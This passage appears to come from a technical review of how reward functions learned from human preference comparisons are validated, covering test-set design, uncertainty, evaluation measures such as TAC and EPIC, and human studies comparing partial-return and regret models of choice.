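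A separate standard test set solves these problems. Katz and colleagues used 70 active queries per person for training and 30 for validation, then tested all 15 participants on the same 75 queries. They made the test queries by drawing random pairs of weight vectors and computing a locally optimal trajectory for each vector. The resulting set represents competent driving under many different priorities. A claim about clumsy or half-trained policies would need test clips of such driving.

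### Validation and cross-validation

Fitting a reward usually involves choices beyond the weights, such as how strong to make a penalty or when to stop training. A validation set, separate from the training and test sets, is used to make these choices. Tien and colleagues used theirs to tune the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters, and to stop training when the validation loss had not improved for ten passes through the data.

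The chosen model's validation score tends to be too high, because a model can score well partly by luck. Suppose forty models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On a validation set of 30 pairs, the best of them will score about 94% on average. Real candidates are trained on the same answers and make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice. The final score should still come from comparisons that were not used to choose the model.

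With too few comparisons for three sets, cross-validation uses the same data for training and testing in turn. A version that separates trajectories works as follows:

1. Divide the trajectories at random into five groups.
2. Fit the weights on comparisons in which both trajectories come from the first four groups.
3. Test them on comparisons in which both come from the fifth group, and ignore those with only one trajectory in it.
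4. Repeat until every group has served as the test group, then pool the results.

With 400 random comparisons, each round trains on about 256 and tests on 16, so the five rounds test only about 80 comparisons in total. A linear reward is quick to fit, so it is practical to test all 400 by fitting the weights separately for each comparison. Each fit uses only the comparisons that share no trajectory with the one being tested, and the resulting weights are used to predict its answer.

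Choosing the penalty requires a second cross-validation inside each training set. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that estimates are biased without this nesting. Another study it cites found severe bias when researchers selected features using the full dataset before cross-validation. A designer who chooses driving features after reading all the comparisons, and then splits the data, makes the same mistake.

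### How precise is a small test set?

If the n test pairs are independent and the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n). At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points for 75 pairs (a 95% interval of about 71% to 89%) and 7.3 points for 30 pairs (about 66% to 94%). Reducing it to 2 points requires 400 pairs.

When two rewards are tested on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose one reward gets 60 of 75 pairs right and the other gets 55. They disagree on nine pairs, and the first is right on seven of those. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur 18% of the time, so the first reward's lead of nearly 7 percentage points is weak evidence that it is better.

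Pairs that share a segment or trajectory are usually not independent, because one wrongly scored trajectory can cause errors in every pair that contains it. For 1,770 pairs at 80% accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of 1 point. But if those pairs come from 60 trajectories, at most 30 of them can be chosen without any two sharing a trajectory. If the true accuracy on pairs containing a given trajectory has a standard deviation of 10 points across trajectories, the standard error is about 2.7 points.

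Nie and colleagues allowed for this dependence. Their test set has 433 pairs of a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, but only 139 trajectories. They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the trajectories, rather than the pairs, with replacement. They weighted each pair by multiplying the number of times each of its two trajectories was drawn. In one task, seven successes and ten failures gave 70 pairs, of which the model got 93% right. The formula for independent pairs gives an interval of 87% to 99%, while the bootstrap gave 79% to 100%.

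The bootstrap cannot measure uncertainty when the model makes no errors on the test pairs. In another task the model got all eight pairs right, so every bootstrap sample also scored 100% and the interval had no width. Nie and colleagues warn that this does not mean certainty. Even with eight independent pairs, a model with a true accuracy of 69% would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Their intervals also leave out the variation from retraining the reward model.

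Answers also cluster by person. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a fixed model's measured loss and its true loss over a whole population. With a fixed number of people, the bound does not shrink to zero however many comparisons each person makes. For example, suppose 15 people judge 75 pairs each, with an average accuracy of 80%, and true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points. Treating the 1,125 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but the correct figure for a claim about new people is 2.4. Unlimited comparisons from the same 15 people would only reduce it to 2.1. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different person, but fitting personal weights requires several answers from each person.

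### The ceiling set by noisy answers

If the driver answers inconsistently, even their true reward weights will not predict every answer. When the driver prefers A to B with probability p, the best prediction is the more likely choice, which is correct with probability max(p, 1−p). The highest expected accuracy on a test set is the average of max(p, 1−p) over its pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward gaps of 0.2, 0.8 and 3 give probabilities of 55%, 69% and 95%, so the highest expected accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each is 73%.

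The maximum test accuracy therefore depends on which pairs are in the test set. Tien and colleagues simulated a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, and under 3% of the labels in their training sets were wrong. A test set with the same error rate would allow an accuracy of about 97%. They also simulated a person who answers 10% of questions wrongly, however easy the questions are, which would lower the maximum to 90%. If the test labels come directly from the true reward, the maximum is 100%, and the score measures agreement with that reward instead of with a person's answers.

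Asking the same person the same questions twice gives an estimate of the ceiling on test accuracy. If the two answers agree on a fraction a of the questions, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. With 82% agreement, it is between 82% and 90%. The upper value applies if all pairs are equally hard, and the lower one if some answers are pure guesses and the rest are certain. The estimate assumes that the two answers are independent, so it is too high if people remember their first answers.

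Disagreement between people limits how accurately a shared reward can predict their preferences, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a pair on which 51% of people prefer one option and 49% the other. A shared reward can predict at most 51% of these answers, while weights fitted to each person could in principle predict all of them.

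## Which measures show whether learned weights generalise?

Held-out accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally, whether the two segments are nearly tied or one is a smooth drive and the other a crash. Researchers therefore use several other measures, and one estimate of the weights can score better than another on one measure but worse on a different one. Some of these measures require the true reward. It is known in simulations, because a researcher writes it to generate the preferences, but not in studies with people.

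| Measure | Needs the true reward? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | No | The test pairs |
| Held-out log-likelihood | No | The test pairs and the length of w |
| Cosine | Yes | No segments, but the units of the features |
| Relative reward | Yes | The best trajectory under each set of weights, in the chosen scenarios |
| TAC | No, human preferences are enough | The trajectories that the person compared |
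| EPIC distance | Yes, or a trusted substitute | Single steps drawn from a chosen distribution |

### Accuracy and log-likelihood

For n test pairs with feature differences ψᵢ (chosen minus rejected),

held-out accuracy = (number of pairs with w·ψᵢ > 0) / n

held-out log-likelihood = Σ log σ(w·ψᵢ)

The second formula, log-likelihood, is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. An estimate that gives every choice a probability of 50% scores −0.69 per pair. A wrong prediction scores −0.80 if the predicted gap in reward is 0.2 and −5.01 if it is 5, so confident errors are penalised heavily. Unlike accuracy, log-likelihood also changes with the length of w.

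With a Bayesian estimate, the formula averages the probability that each candidate set of weights gives to the whole set of test answers, then takes the logarithm. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used this version in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, in a study where people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one trajectory. Their appendix discusses the merits of three measures. Log-likelihood works with real people because it does not need the true weights, but its value has no direct interpretation, so they consider it better suited to comparing methods. They also warn that noise affects it strongly. A model that expects very noisy answers gives every answer a reasonable probability, so its wrong predictions lower the log-likelihood only slightly.

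### Cosine and relative reward

If the true weights w* are known, the estimate ŵ can be compared with them directly:

cosine = ŵ·w* / (|ŵ| |w*|)

The robotics literature uses the term alignment for the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. Wilde and colleagues consider it an advantage that the cosine is global, with no separate values for training and test data. However, unless it is exactly 1, it doesn't directly show how well a robot will behave. It also depends on the units of the features, although the predictions do not. Biyik and colleagues used the cosine in simulations but noted that later work had found drawbacks in it. They also reported held-out log-likelihood.

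Relative reward measures behaviour instead. A planner finds the best trajectory under the estimated weights and the best one under the true weights, and the true weights score both. If Φ(w) stands for the summed features of the best trajectory under w, then

relative reward = w*·Φ(ŵ) / w*·Φ(w*)

Different weights often lead to the same best trajectory, so the relative reward can be 1 when the cosine is well below 1. The main limitation of the relative reward, according to the same appendix, is that it covers only scenarios with computed trajectories. Adding test scenarios to the training ones reduces this problem. The ratio also assumes positive rewards. For the driver in the first example, who gave one segment −1.9 and the other −2.7, choosing the worse segment would give a relative reward of 1.42. Regret, the difference between the two rewards, avoids this error.

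In a simulated driving task with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared slider answers with a choice of "first", "second" or "about equal". After 20 queries selected for their expected information, the cosine was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the choice, and the relative reward was 1 and 0.97. The weights learned with the slider were still clearly wrong, but the trajectory that scored highest under them was the best of the 200 available.

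In two studies, 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm to serve a drink. Weights learned from slider answers gave a significantly higher log-likelihood on ten random held-out queries than weights learned from the other kind of answer, but people's ratings of the trajectories the robot then chose did not differ significantly between the two.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the TAC to measure how closely a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. It is Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation with a correction for ties:

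TAC = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and D is the number they order in opposite ways. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and T₂ is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example has three drives, worth 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, is worth 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would prefer the reverse. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

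Without ties, the TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% is a TAC of 0.6. Like accuracy, it measures generalisation only when calculated on held-out comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports the TAC of five methods against the true reward, but on trajectories encountered during training, so the figures apply only to behaviour from those runs. The paper's own method scored highest in two of three simulated tasks, with 0.72 for a walking robot and 0.63 for a standing humanoid. In the third it scored 0.60, while the best rival reached 0.88.

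The score also varies with the sample of trajectories. In a small grid world, Muslimani and colleagues computed the TAC of 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories and on smaller sets, then ranked the functions by score. The average correlation with the ranking from all 1,200 trajectories was 0.83 for sets of 12, 0.93 for sets of 25 and 0.98 for sets of 100. All the sets came from the same sampling method, which mixed poor, middling and good runs, so the result does not cover behaviour that the method never produced.

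### EPIC distance

Two rewards can look different and still lead to the same best behaviour. For example, a designer might add a bonus for moving towards a goal and an equal charge for moving away. This is potential-based shaping, which adds γV(s′) − V(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′. V is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The EPIC distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced, ignores such differences. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

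R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average E is over random states S and S′ and random actions A. Any shaping term cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of steps, the distance is

EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and it is never more than 1. Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC is also unaffected by shaping and positive scaling, but only for infinite trajectories with the same distribution of starting states. In a short segment, the shaping term for the last state does not vanish, so two equivalent rewards can rank the same segments differently.

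EPIC measures the distance between two rewards on single steps rather than whole segments, and it can miss an error if the steps it uses rarely include the place where the reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a maze reward that was correct everywhere except at one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. The distance to the true reward was 0.00005 on steps from an expert policy and 0.017 on steps from a random policy. It was 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often. A policy trained on this reward had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. A reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.057 on the same mixture, and its policy had a return of −5.6. This learned reward also did well in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

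They also prove that the loss from training on the wrong reward is at most 16K|R|·EPIC/(1 − γ), where |R| is the typical size of the true reward and K is large if the best policies often take steps that are rare in the chosen distribution. The bound is loose, because even with K = 1 and a reward that is always 1 or −1, it excludes no possible loss unless the EPIC distance is below 0.125. A small EPIC distance measured on badly chosen steps gives little assurance, as later results on misidentified rewards also show.

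Some measures need a reference reward, which real applications lack. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a substitute from a much larger set of human data. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) uses log-likelihood, EPIC and a ranking measure to choose queries, and compares candidate rewards with each other instead of with the unknown true one.

### A case where the measures disagree

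Suppose the two features are again speed and lane-keeping, and the true weights are (0.8, 0.6). Estimate A is (1, 0), which ignores lane-keeping, and estimate B is (0.6, 0.8). The car can follow trajectory X, with features (1, 0.5), or trajectory Y, with features (0.6, 1).

| | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.10 | 1.08 | X |
| Estimate A | 1.00 | 0.60 | X |
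| Estimate B | 1.00 | 1.16 | Y |

The cosine is 0.80 for A and 0.96 for B, yet A picks the better trajectory and B picks the worse one. B's choice loses only 0.02 of a possible 1.10 in true reward, about 2%. Accuracy against the true order is 100% for A and 0% for B on this pair, which makes B look far worse than it is.

B scores better on log-likelihood. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the driver picks X only 50.5% of the time, and B's prediction of 46% is closer to this than A's 60%. The expected log-likelihood of an answer is −0.711 for A and −0.697 for B, and the best possible value is −0.693.

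The TAC depends on which other trajectories are in the set. On X and Y alone, it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Adding two poor drives, V with features (0.7, 0) and Z with features (0.4, 0.6), makes the true order X, Y, Z, V. A's order is X, V, Y, Z, which reverses two of the six pairs, and B's is Y, X, Z, V, which reverses one. The TAC is now 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B, but the relative rewards are still 1 and 0.98 because X is still first in A's order and Y is still first in B's.

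If the standardised features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation in the EPIC formula equals the cosine, and the EPIC distances are 0.32 for A and 0.14 for B. Measuring lane-keeping in units ten times smaller raises the two cosines to 0.997 and 0.998. The EPIC distances do not change, because the smaller units also increase the spread of that feature.

A is the better choice if X and Y are the only options that matter. B is safer if the weights will be used elsewhere, because under A a small gain in speed outweighs any loss of lane-keeping.

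### What TAC improved in studies with people

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the TAC helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose rewards for an agent that has to find food and water on a 4 × 4 grid and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly picked one of two reward functions. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward performed better.

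| | Reward functions only | With TAC | With TAC and a plot of the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with the TAC alone, but this difference was not significant, and the times exclude the work of producing the ranking. The "expert" was the task's own performance score, so the ranking had none of the inconsistency of human answers. The choices were also easy in one respect, because in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward spent fewer than 2 of 200 steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one spent about 30 to 52.

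A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task. Eleven practitioners were asked to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation where a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the TAC.

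Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts in the TAC group and 20% in the other group, a significant difference (p = 0.042). The second group had only five people, and its mean and standard error were both 0.20, so one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more success among those five would have changed the result considerably. People reported 30% less workload with the TAC, but they still changed the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it.

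The researchers therefore trained rewards to maximise the TAC directly. Counting correct pairs gives no gradient to follow, so their loss, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth function:

loss = 1 − average of tanh(α w·ψᵢ)

α sets how sharply the function separates right from wrong. The loss on one pair never exceeds 2, so a badly mispredicted answer has little influence, whereas under cross-entropy its influence remains large. As α grows, the rewards with the lowest loss on noiseless data are exactly those that agree with every training answer. If the reward is linear, the weights of these rewards fill the cone described earlier, so weights with a perfect training TAC can still disagree on some unseen pairs.

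| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | No |
| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | No (p = 0.055) |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | No |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | Yes |

In the Gran Turismo test, the comparisons covered 19 cars, and the trained policies drove all 552 cars in the game on the same track. The only learned weight, on progress along the track, was 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with cross-entropy. Because both weights are positive, they give the same ranking of drives on progress alone, and therefore the same TAC. Lap times differed because of the size of this weight relative to the fixed weights on other features. In Hopper, policies trained on the true reward reached 2,540, so both learned rewards were far from adequate.

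### For and against ranking measures

Ranking measures do not require training a policy, which takes a lot of compute and can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. They also reveal errors that a trained policy may hide. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three states. The user ranks them first, second and third, but the learned reward swaps the last two. The agent still goes to the best state, so its behaviour looks perfect. If that state later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the worst one. A ranking measure detects the error beforehand, with a TAC of 0.33.

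The same property can mislead when the best state is always available, because the swapped pair then has no effect on behaviour. Policy training pushes the agent towards the highest rewards, so the few trajectories ranked at the top matter much more than the rest. Suppose a learned reward orders 100 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, which gives an accuracy of 98% and a TAC of 0.96, but an agent choosing among these trajectories would pick the worst. The agent would pick the best trajectory under a reward that ranks it first and reverses all the others, even though that reward has a TAC of −0.96.

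Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, found a related weakness in experiments. They took the true reward for two simulated tasks and added a small or large bonus for an unrelated second goal. The TAC was 1 for the true reward and for both altered versions. Every comparison was between an expert policy and a half-trained one, and even the altered rewards ordered these correctly. More varied trajectories might have exposed the difference, which is why Muslimani and colleagues recommend them.

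Wang and colleagues instead build a series of policies that improve step by step from rejected to preferred behaviour, then check whether the reward ranks them in that order. In the grid task, their score was 0.98 for the true reward, 0.64 with the small bonus and 0.48 with the large one. The method assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one optimal expert, and a high score is valid only for behaviour that the data cover.

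*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used subsets of 400 preferences to test whether the TAC predicts which trained agents people will prefer, and found it reliable only above a certain dataset size. The paper's main experiments collected at most 40 preferences, and it concludes that filtering rewards by TAC probably contributed little to those experiments. When the aim is to train a policy, the most direct check is relearning, which tests the frozen reward on the behaviour that a new policy finds.

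## How well do learned weights predict people's choices on unseen segments?

Learned weights can mispredict a person's choice for several reasons besides a shortage of training comparisons. The features may leave out something the person cares about or measure it wrongly. The model of choice may wrongly assume that the person compares total rewards. The person may also answer inconsistently, which limits accuracy however good the weights are. Studies with human answers differ in which of these errors they rule out, so their results are not directly comparable.

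### Features that cannot express the preference

Katz and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy depends on the features. For each of their 15 drivers, they compared two rewards. One used only the four hand-made features (lane-keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance), and the other added the learned fifth feature. They trained the network behind the fifth feature 40 times, kept the five versions that did best on the validation queries, and averaged those versions' accuracy on the 75 test queries.

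The fifth feature improved test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. Drivers with small gains tended to be those whose choices the other four features already predicted well. Driver 3, the only one whose accuracy did not improve, had the highest accuracy with those four features alone.

For one driver, a gain of 2% is one or two of the 75 answers, well within sampling error. The consistency across drivers is better evidence. If the extra feature were as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it, at least 14 of 15 drivers would improve by chance only about once in 2,000 studies. But the test clips were all built from the four hand-made features, so the result may not hold for the different driving that a five-feature reward would favour.

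The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other vehicle. The four hand-made features already used this information, so the gains came from the shape of the features rather than new information. For example, the hand-made heading feature is the sine of the heading angle, which is highest for driving straight ahead, lower for facing sideways and lowest for facing backwards. For driver 1, the network's output peaked sharply at straight ahead and fell quickly to its minimum, so facing backwards scored no lower than facing sideways.

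Distance alone does not indicate which vehicle is in front, so this network could not learn a preference for being ahead or behind. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, driver 1's feature favoured being ahead of the other vehicle. The extra input did not have the same effect for every driver.

The four-feature rewards also obscured differences between people. For each driver, the researchers picked the trajectory with the highest learned reward out of 10,000. With four features, these trajectories were almost identical for everyone except driver 13, who had chosen many clips of backward driving. With five features, they varied more, and all were safe except that of driver 3, the one person whose accuracy had not improved.

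### Replacing the weighted sum

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) kept hand-made features but replaced the weights with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the rewards of any set of trajectories as jointly normal, with correlations that depend on how similar their features are. In the standard form, the correlation is exp(−θd²), where d is the distance between two trajectories' features and θ controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With θ = 1, the correlation is 0.78 for trajectories half a unit apart and 0.02 for trajectories two units apart.

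With a Gaussian process reward, an answer about one trajectory changes the predictions for similar trajectories and has almost no effect on distant ones. With a linear reward, an answer that favours a slightly higher speed raises the predicted reward of every further increase in speed. A Gaussian process can represent a reward that rises with speed and then falls, but it needs training comparisons near the segments it will evaluate.

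In the user study, ten people taught a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9, and the robot had no access to the scores or the positions of the targets. The reward had two features, the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward in these features is always highest at the extremes of speed and angle, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle.

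Each person answered 15 queries for each of three methods, plus five random queries that served as the test set. They then rated the shot that each learned reward scored highest.

| Reward | Training queries | Test accuracy | Rating of the shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Active | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear weights | Active | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |

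The Gaussian process with active queries was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures, but the accuracies come from only 50 test answers, five from each of ten people. It predicted 37 of them correctly, and each alternative predicted 31. The ratings are stronger evidence that the linear reward was unsuitable. They also differed between the two alternatives even though their accuracies were equal, perhaps because five random pairs are rarely enough to test whether a reward peaks in the right place.

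In simulations where the true reward was linear, the more flexible Gaussian process eventually performed as well as the linear model but needed more data.

### Partial return or regret?

The studies above assume that people compare the total reward of each clip, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe one car speeding towards a wall and another that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. The first car has lost no reward when its clip ends, so it has the higher partial return, but most viewers would probably prefer the second clip.

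They proposed that people instead compare regret, which measures how far a segment departs from the best available decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

V is the value of a state, the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from that state onwards. A segment made up of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and every other segment has positive regret. The probability of preferring A to B is σ(regret of B − regret of A), where σ is the same logistic function as before.

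When outcomes depend on chance, this formula would penalise a good decision that turns out badly. The general definition therefore adds up V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps, where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For example, buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

The experiment used a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move has a reward of −1 on plain road and −2 on brick, and reaching the destination has a reward of +50. Suppose the van is on a road without side turnings, six moves from the destination. In segment A it makes three moves towards the destination, one of them on brick. In segment B it makes three moves away from it, all on plain road.

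| | Partial return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | −4 | 44 | 48 | 0 |
| Segment B | −3 | 44 | 41 | 6 |

People who compare partial returns would choose B 73% of the time, while people who compare regret would choose A more than 99% of the time. The two models agree if both segments start in the same state, finish the task and involve no chance, because V(start) cancels and V(end) is zero.

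Under the regret model, predicting a choice on an unseen pair also requires knowing the rest of the map, because the value of a segment's last state depends on it. Moving the destination can therefore reverse a person's preference between the same two segments. The cone test no longer applies directly, because the best behaviour after a segment depends on the weights w, so the difference in score is no longer w multiplied by a fixed ψ.

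### Which model fits human answers better?

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned the rewards as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which costs 50, to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

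Everyone had learned the same reward function, so the researchers could compare the two models of choice using the true weights. This ruled out errors from missing features or badly estimated weights. They fitted only a scaling factor and measured cross-entropy loss with tenfold cross-validation. The mean test loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. These losses equal those from giving each actual answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers with much confidence.

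A second analysis supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards inside the clip. The difference in regret between two segments is the difference in their partial returns plus the difference in how much each improves the value of the van's position. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still had a significant rank correlation of about 0.3 or more with the change in value. The researchers tested this for the two sizes of difference that had enough suitable data.

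The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, but Knox and colleagues note that people with little expertise are less likely to do so. The researchers deliberately chose a task in which bad moves are easy to see but the best route is usually hard to find. The regret model still fitted better, but a robot arm with many joints could be a harder test.

### Effect on the learned reward

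The same study also learned reward weights from the human answers under each model and computed the best policy for each set of weights. It scored policies on a scale where 0 is the return of random moves and 1 is the best possible return, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. To vary the amount of data, it divided the 1,812 preferences into equal training sets. It also tested the learned rewards on 100 other randomly generated maps with the same true reward function.

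| Preferences per training set | Number of sets | Original map | 100 other maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 | 100 | Regret near-optimal more often, but p = 0.076 | Similar |
| About 36 | 50 | Regret near-optimal more often (p = 0.003) | Regret somewhat better |
| About 91 | 20 | Regret near-optimal more often (p = 0.007) | Partial return fails about twice as often |
| About 181 | 10 | Both always near-optimal, regret slightly higher (p = 0.028) | Similar |
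| About 362 | 5 | Both always near-optimal, regret slightly higher (p = 0.043) | Partial return fails about twice as often |
| 906 or 1,812 | 2 or 1 | Both always near-optimal | Similar |

"Fails" means the policy is not near-optimal. None of the differences on the other maps was statistically significant (p > 0.2 at every size), so the study does not establish that regret leads to better transfer. These results concern policy return, so they don't show how often the learned weights would predict a person's choice on a new map.

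The table also makes the partial return model look better than it is. About a fifth of the preferences came from a second round of data collection, which the researchers ran only to help that model. With only the first round's data, the policy trained on the partial return model's reward scored −12.7, far worse than random moves, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999.

The cause was the constant that comparisons between equal-length segments cannot reveal. Adding 2 to every move's reward changes it from −1 to +1, so the van earns the most reward by never arriving. The second round included segments that ended early. The researchers set the reward after a task ends to zero, so these segments gave the partial return model a reference point. Removing only these comparisons returned the score to −12.7.

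The regret model takes more work to fit because the algorithm has to re-estimate the best behaviour whenever it changes the weights. Knox and colleagues approximated this step using the features that a fixed set of policies would go on to accumulate. In simulations with 100 maps and 30 comparisons per map, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial return model on 73, when each learned from answers that followed its own rule. When each learned from answers that followed the other's rule, partial return did better, partly because the fitted "reward" can then approximate an advantage function, which scores each action against the best alternative. So regret is not necessarily the safer assumption when we don't know how people judge the clips.

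### Influencing people to answer as the model assumes

Instead of changing the model to suit people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tried to change how people answer. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used three methods:

- displaying the partial return or regret of each segment next to the clip;
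- teaching people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it;
- replacing the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one about "immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or "decision-making" (for regret).

Calculating the displayed numbers requires the true reward, so that method only shows how far people can be influenced in principle. The other two would work in practice. In one version of the teaching experiment, people learned the rule with the delivery van and then judged clips of a spaceship in a grid with different rewards.

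The next table shows how often each rule matched people's answers when applied to the true reward without noise. The control groups received no such influence.

| Method | People per group | Partial return: control → influenced | Regret: control → influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Rule taught, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
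| Rule taught, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question reworded | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The control groups' answers also support regret, which matched more of them than partial return did in every experiment. Partial return is the standard assumption, but even with the true reward weights it matched only 49% to 60% of these uninfluenced answers. Participants could also say that two segments were equally good, so 50% is not an exact chance level.

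Displaying or teaching a rule had a large effect within the same task. Teaching regret had no effect in the spaceship task, and participants there found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them, but the control group's answers were already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement. Rewording the question had a significant effect only when it steered people towards partial return. In a version of the van task with tunnels that lead to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted answers in the intended direction.

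Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests of each model's fit treat their answers as independent observations, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned rewards from each group's answers, using training sets of different sizes. Rewards learned from people who were shown either partial return or regret led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from the control group. Rewording the question also had this effect in the task without tunnels. These conclusions come from comparing plotted curves, without a significance test.

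Answers that fitted the assumed rule better did not always produce better rewards. People who learned the partial return rule in the van task followed it in 75.5% of answers, but the rewards learned from those answers did worse than the control group's. The researchers suspected that the undetected constant was again the cause, since this experiment used random segments and had no special round of early endings. Adding 50 simulated comparisons with early endings led to near-optimal policies more often. In the spaceship task, the answers of people influenced towards regret fitted that rule no better than the control group's but produced better rewards.

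### Does influence make the feedback less genuine?

This method aims to change how people turn their underlying reward function into answers without changing the reward function itself. In these experiments the researchers could check the result because they taught everyone the same reward function. In practice nobody knows a person's true reward function, and people might follow a rule they disagree with. Weights learned from such answers could predict further answers given under the same rule but not what people would choose freely.

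Participants' opinions give some support to this concern. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people who had learned the partial return rule in the van task rated it 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. A rule that people accept seems less likely to distort their answers, which is an argument for teaching regret despite the greater effort.

However, every question influences the answers to some degree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system. If the interface influences people anyway, there is a case for choosing that influence deliberately. A test set of answers to the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" would show whether the learned weights still predict people's choices without the deliberate influence.

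In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each segment's total reward above the clip, as a guide for unclear pairs. In one type of comparison, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total, because a segment that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The reward may have lacked a feature for smooth movement, or the volunteers may have been judging the quality of the decisions. The first explanation would call for a new feature, and the second for a new model of choice.

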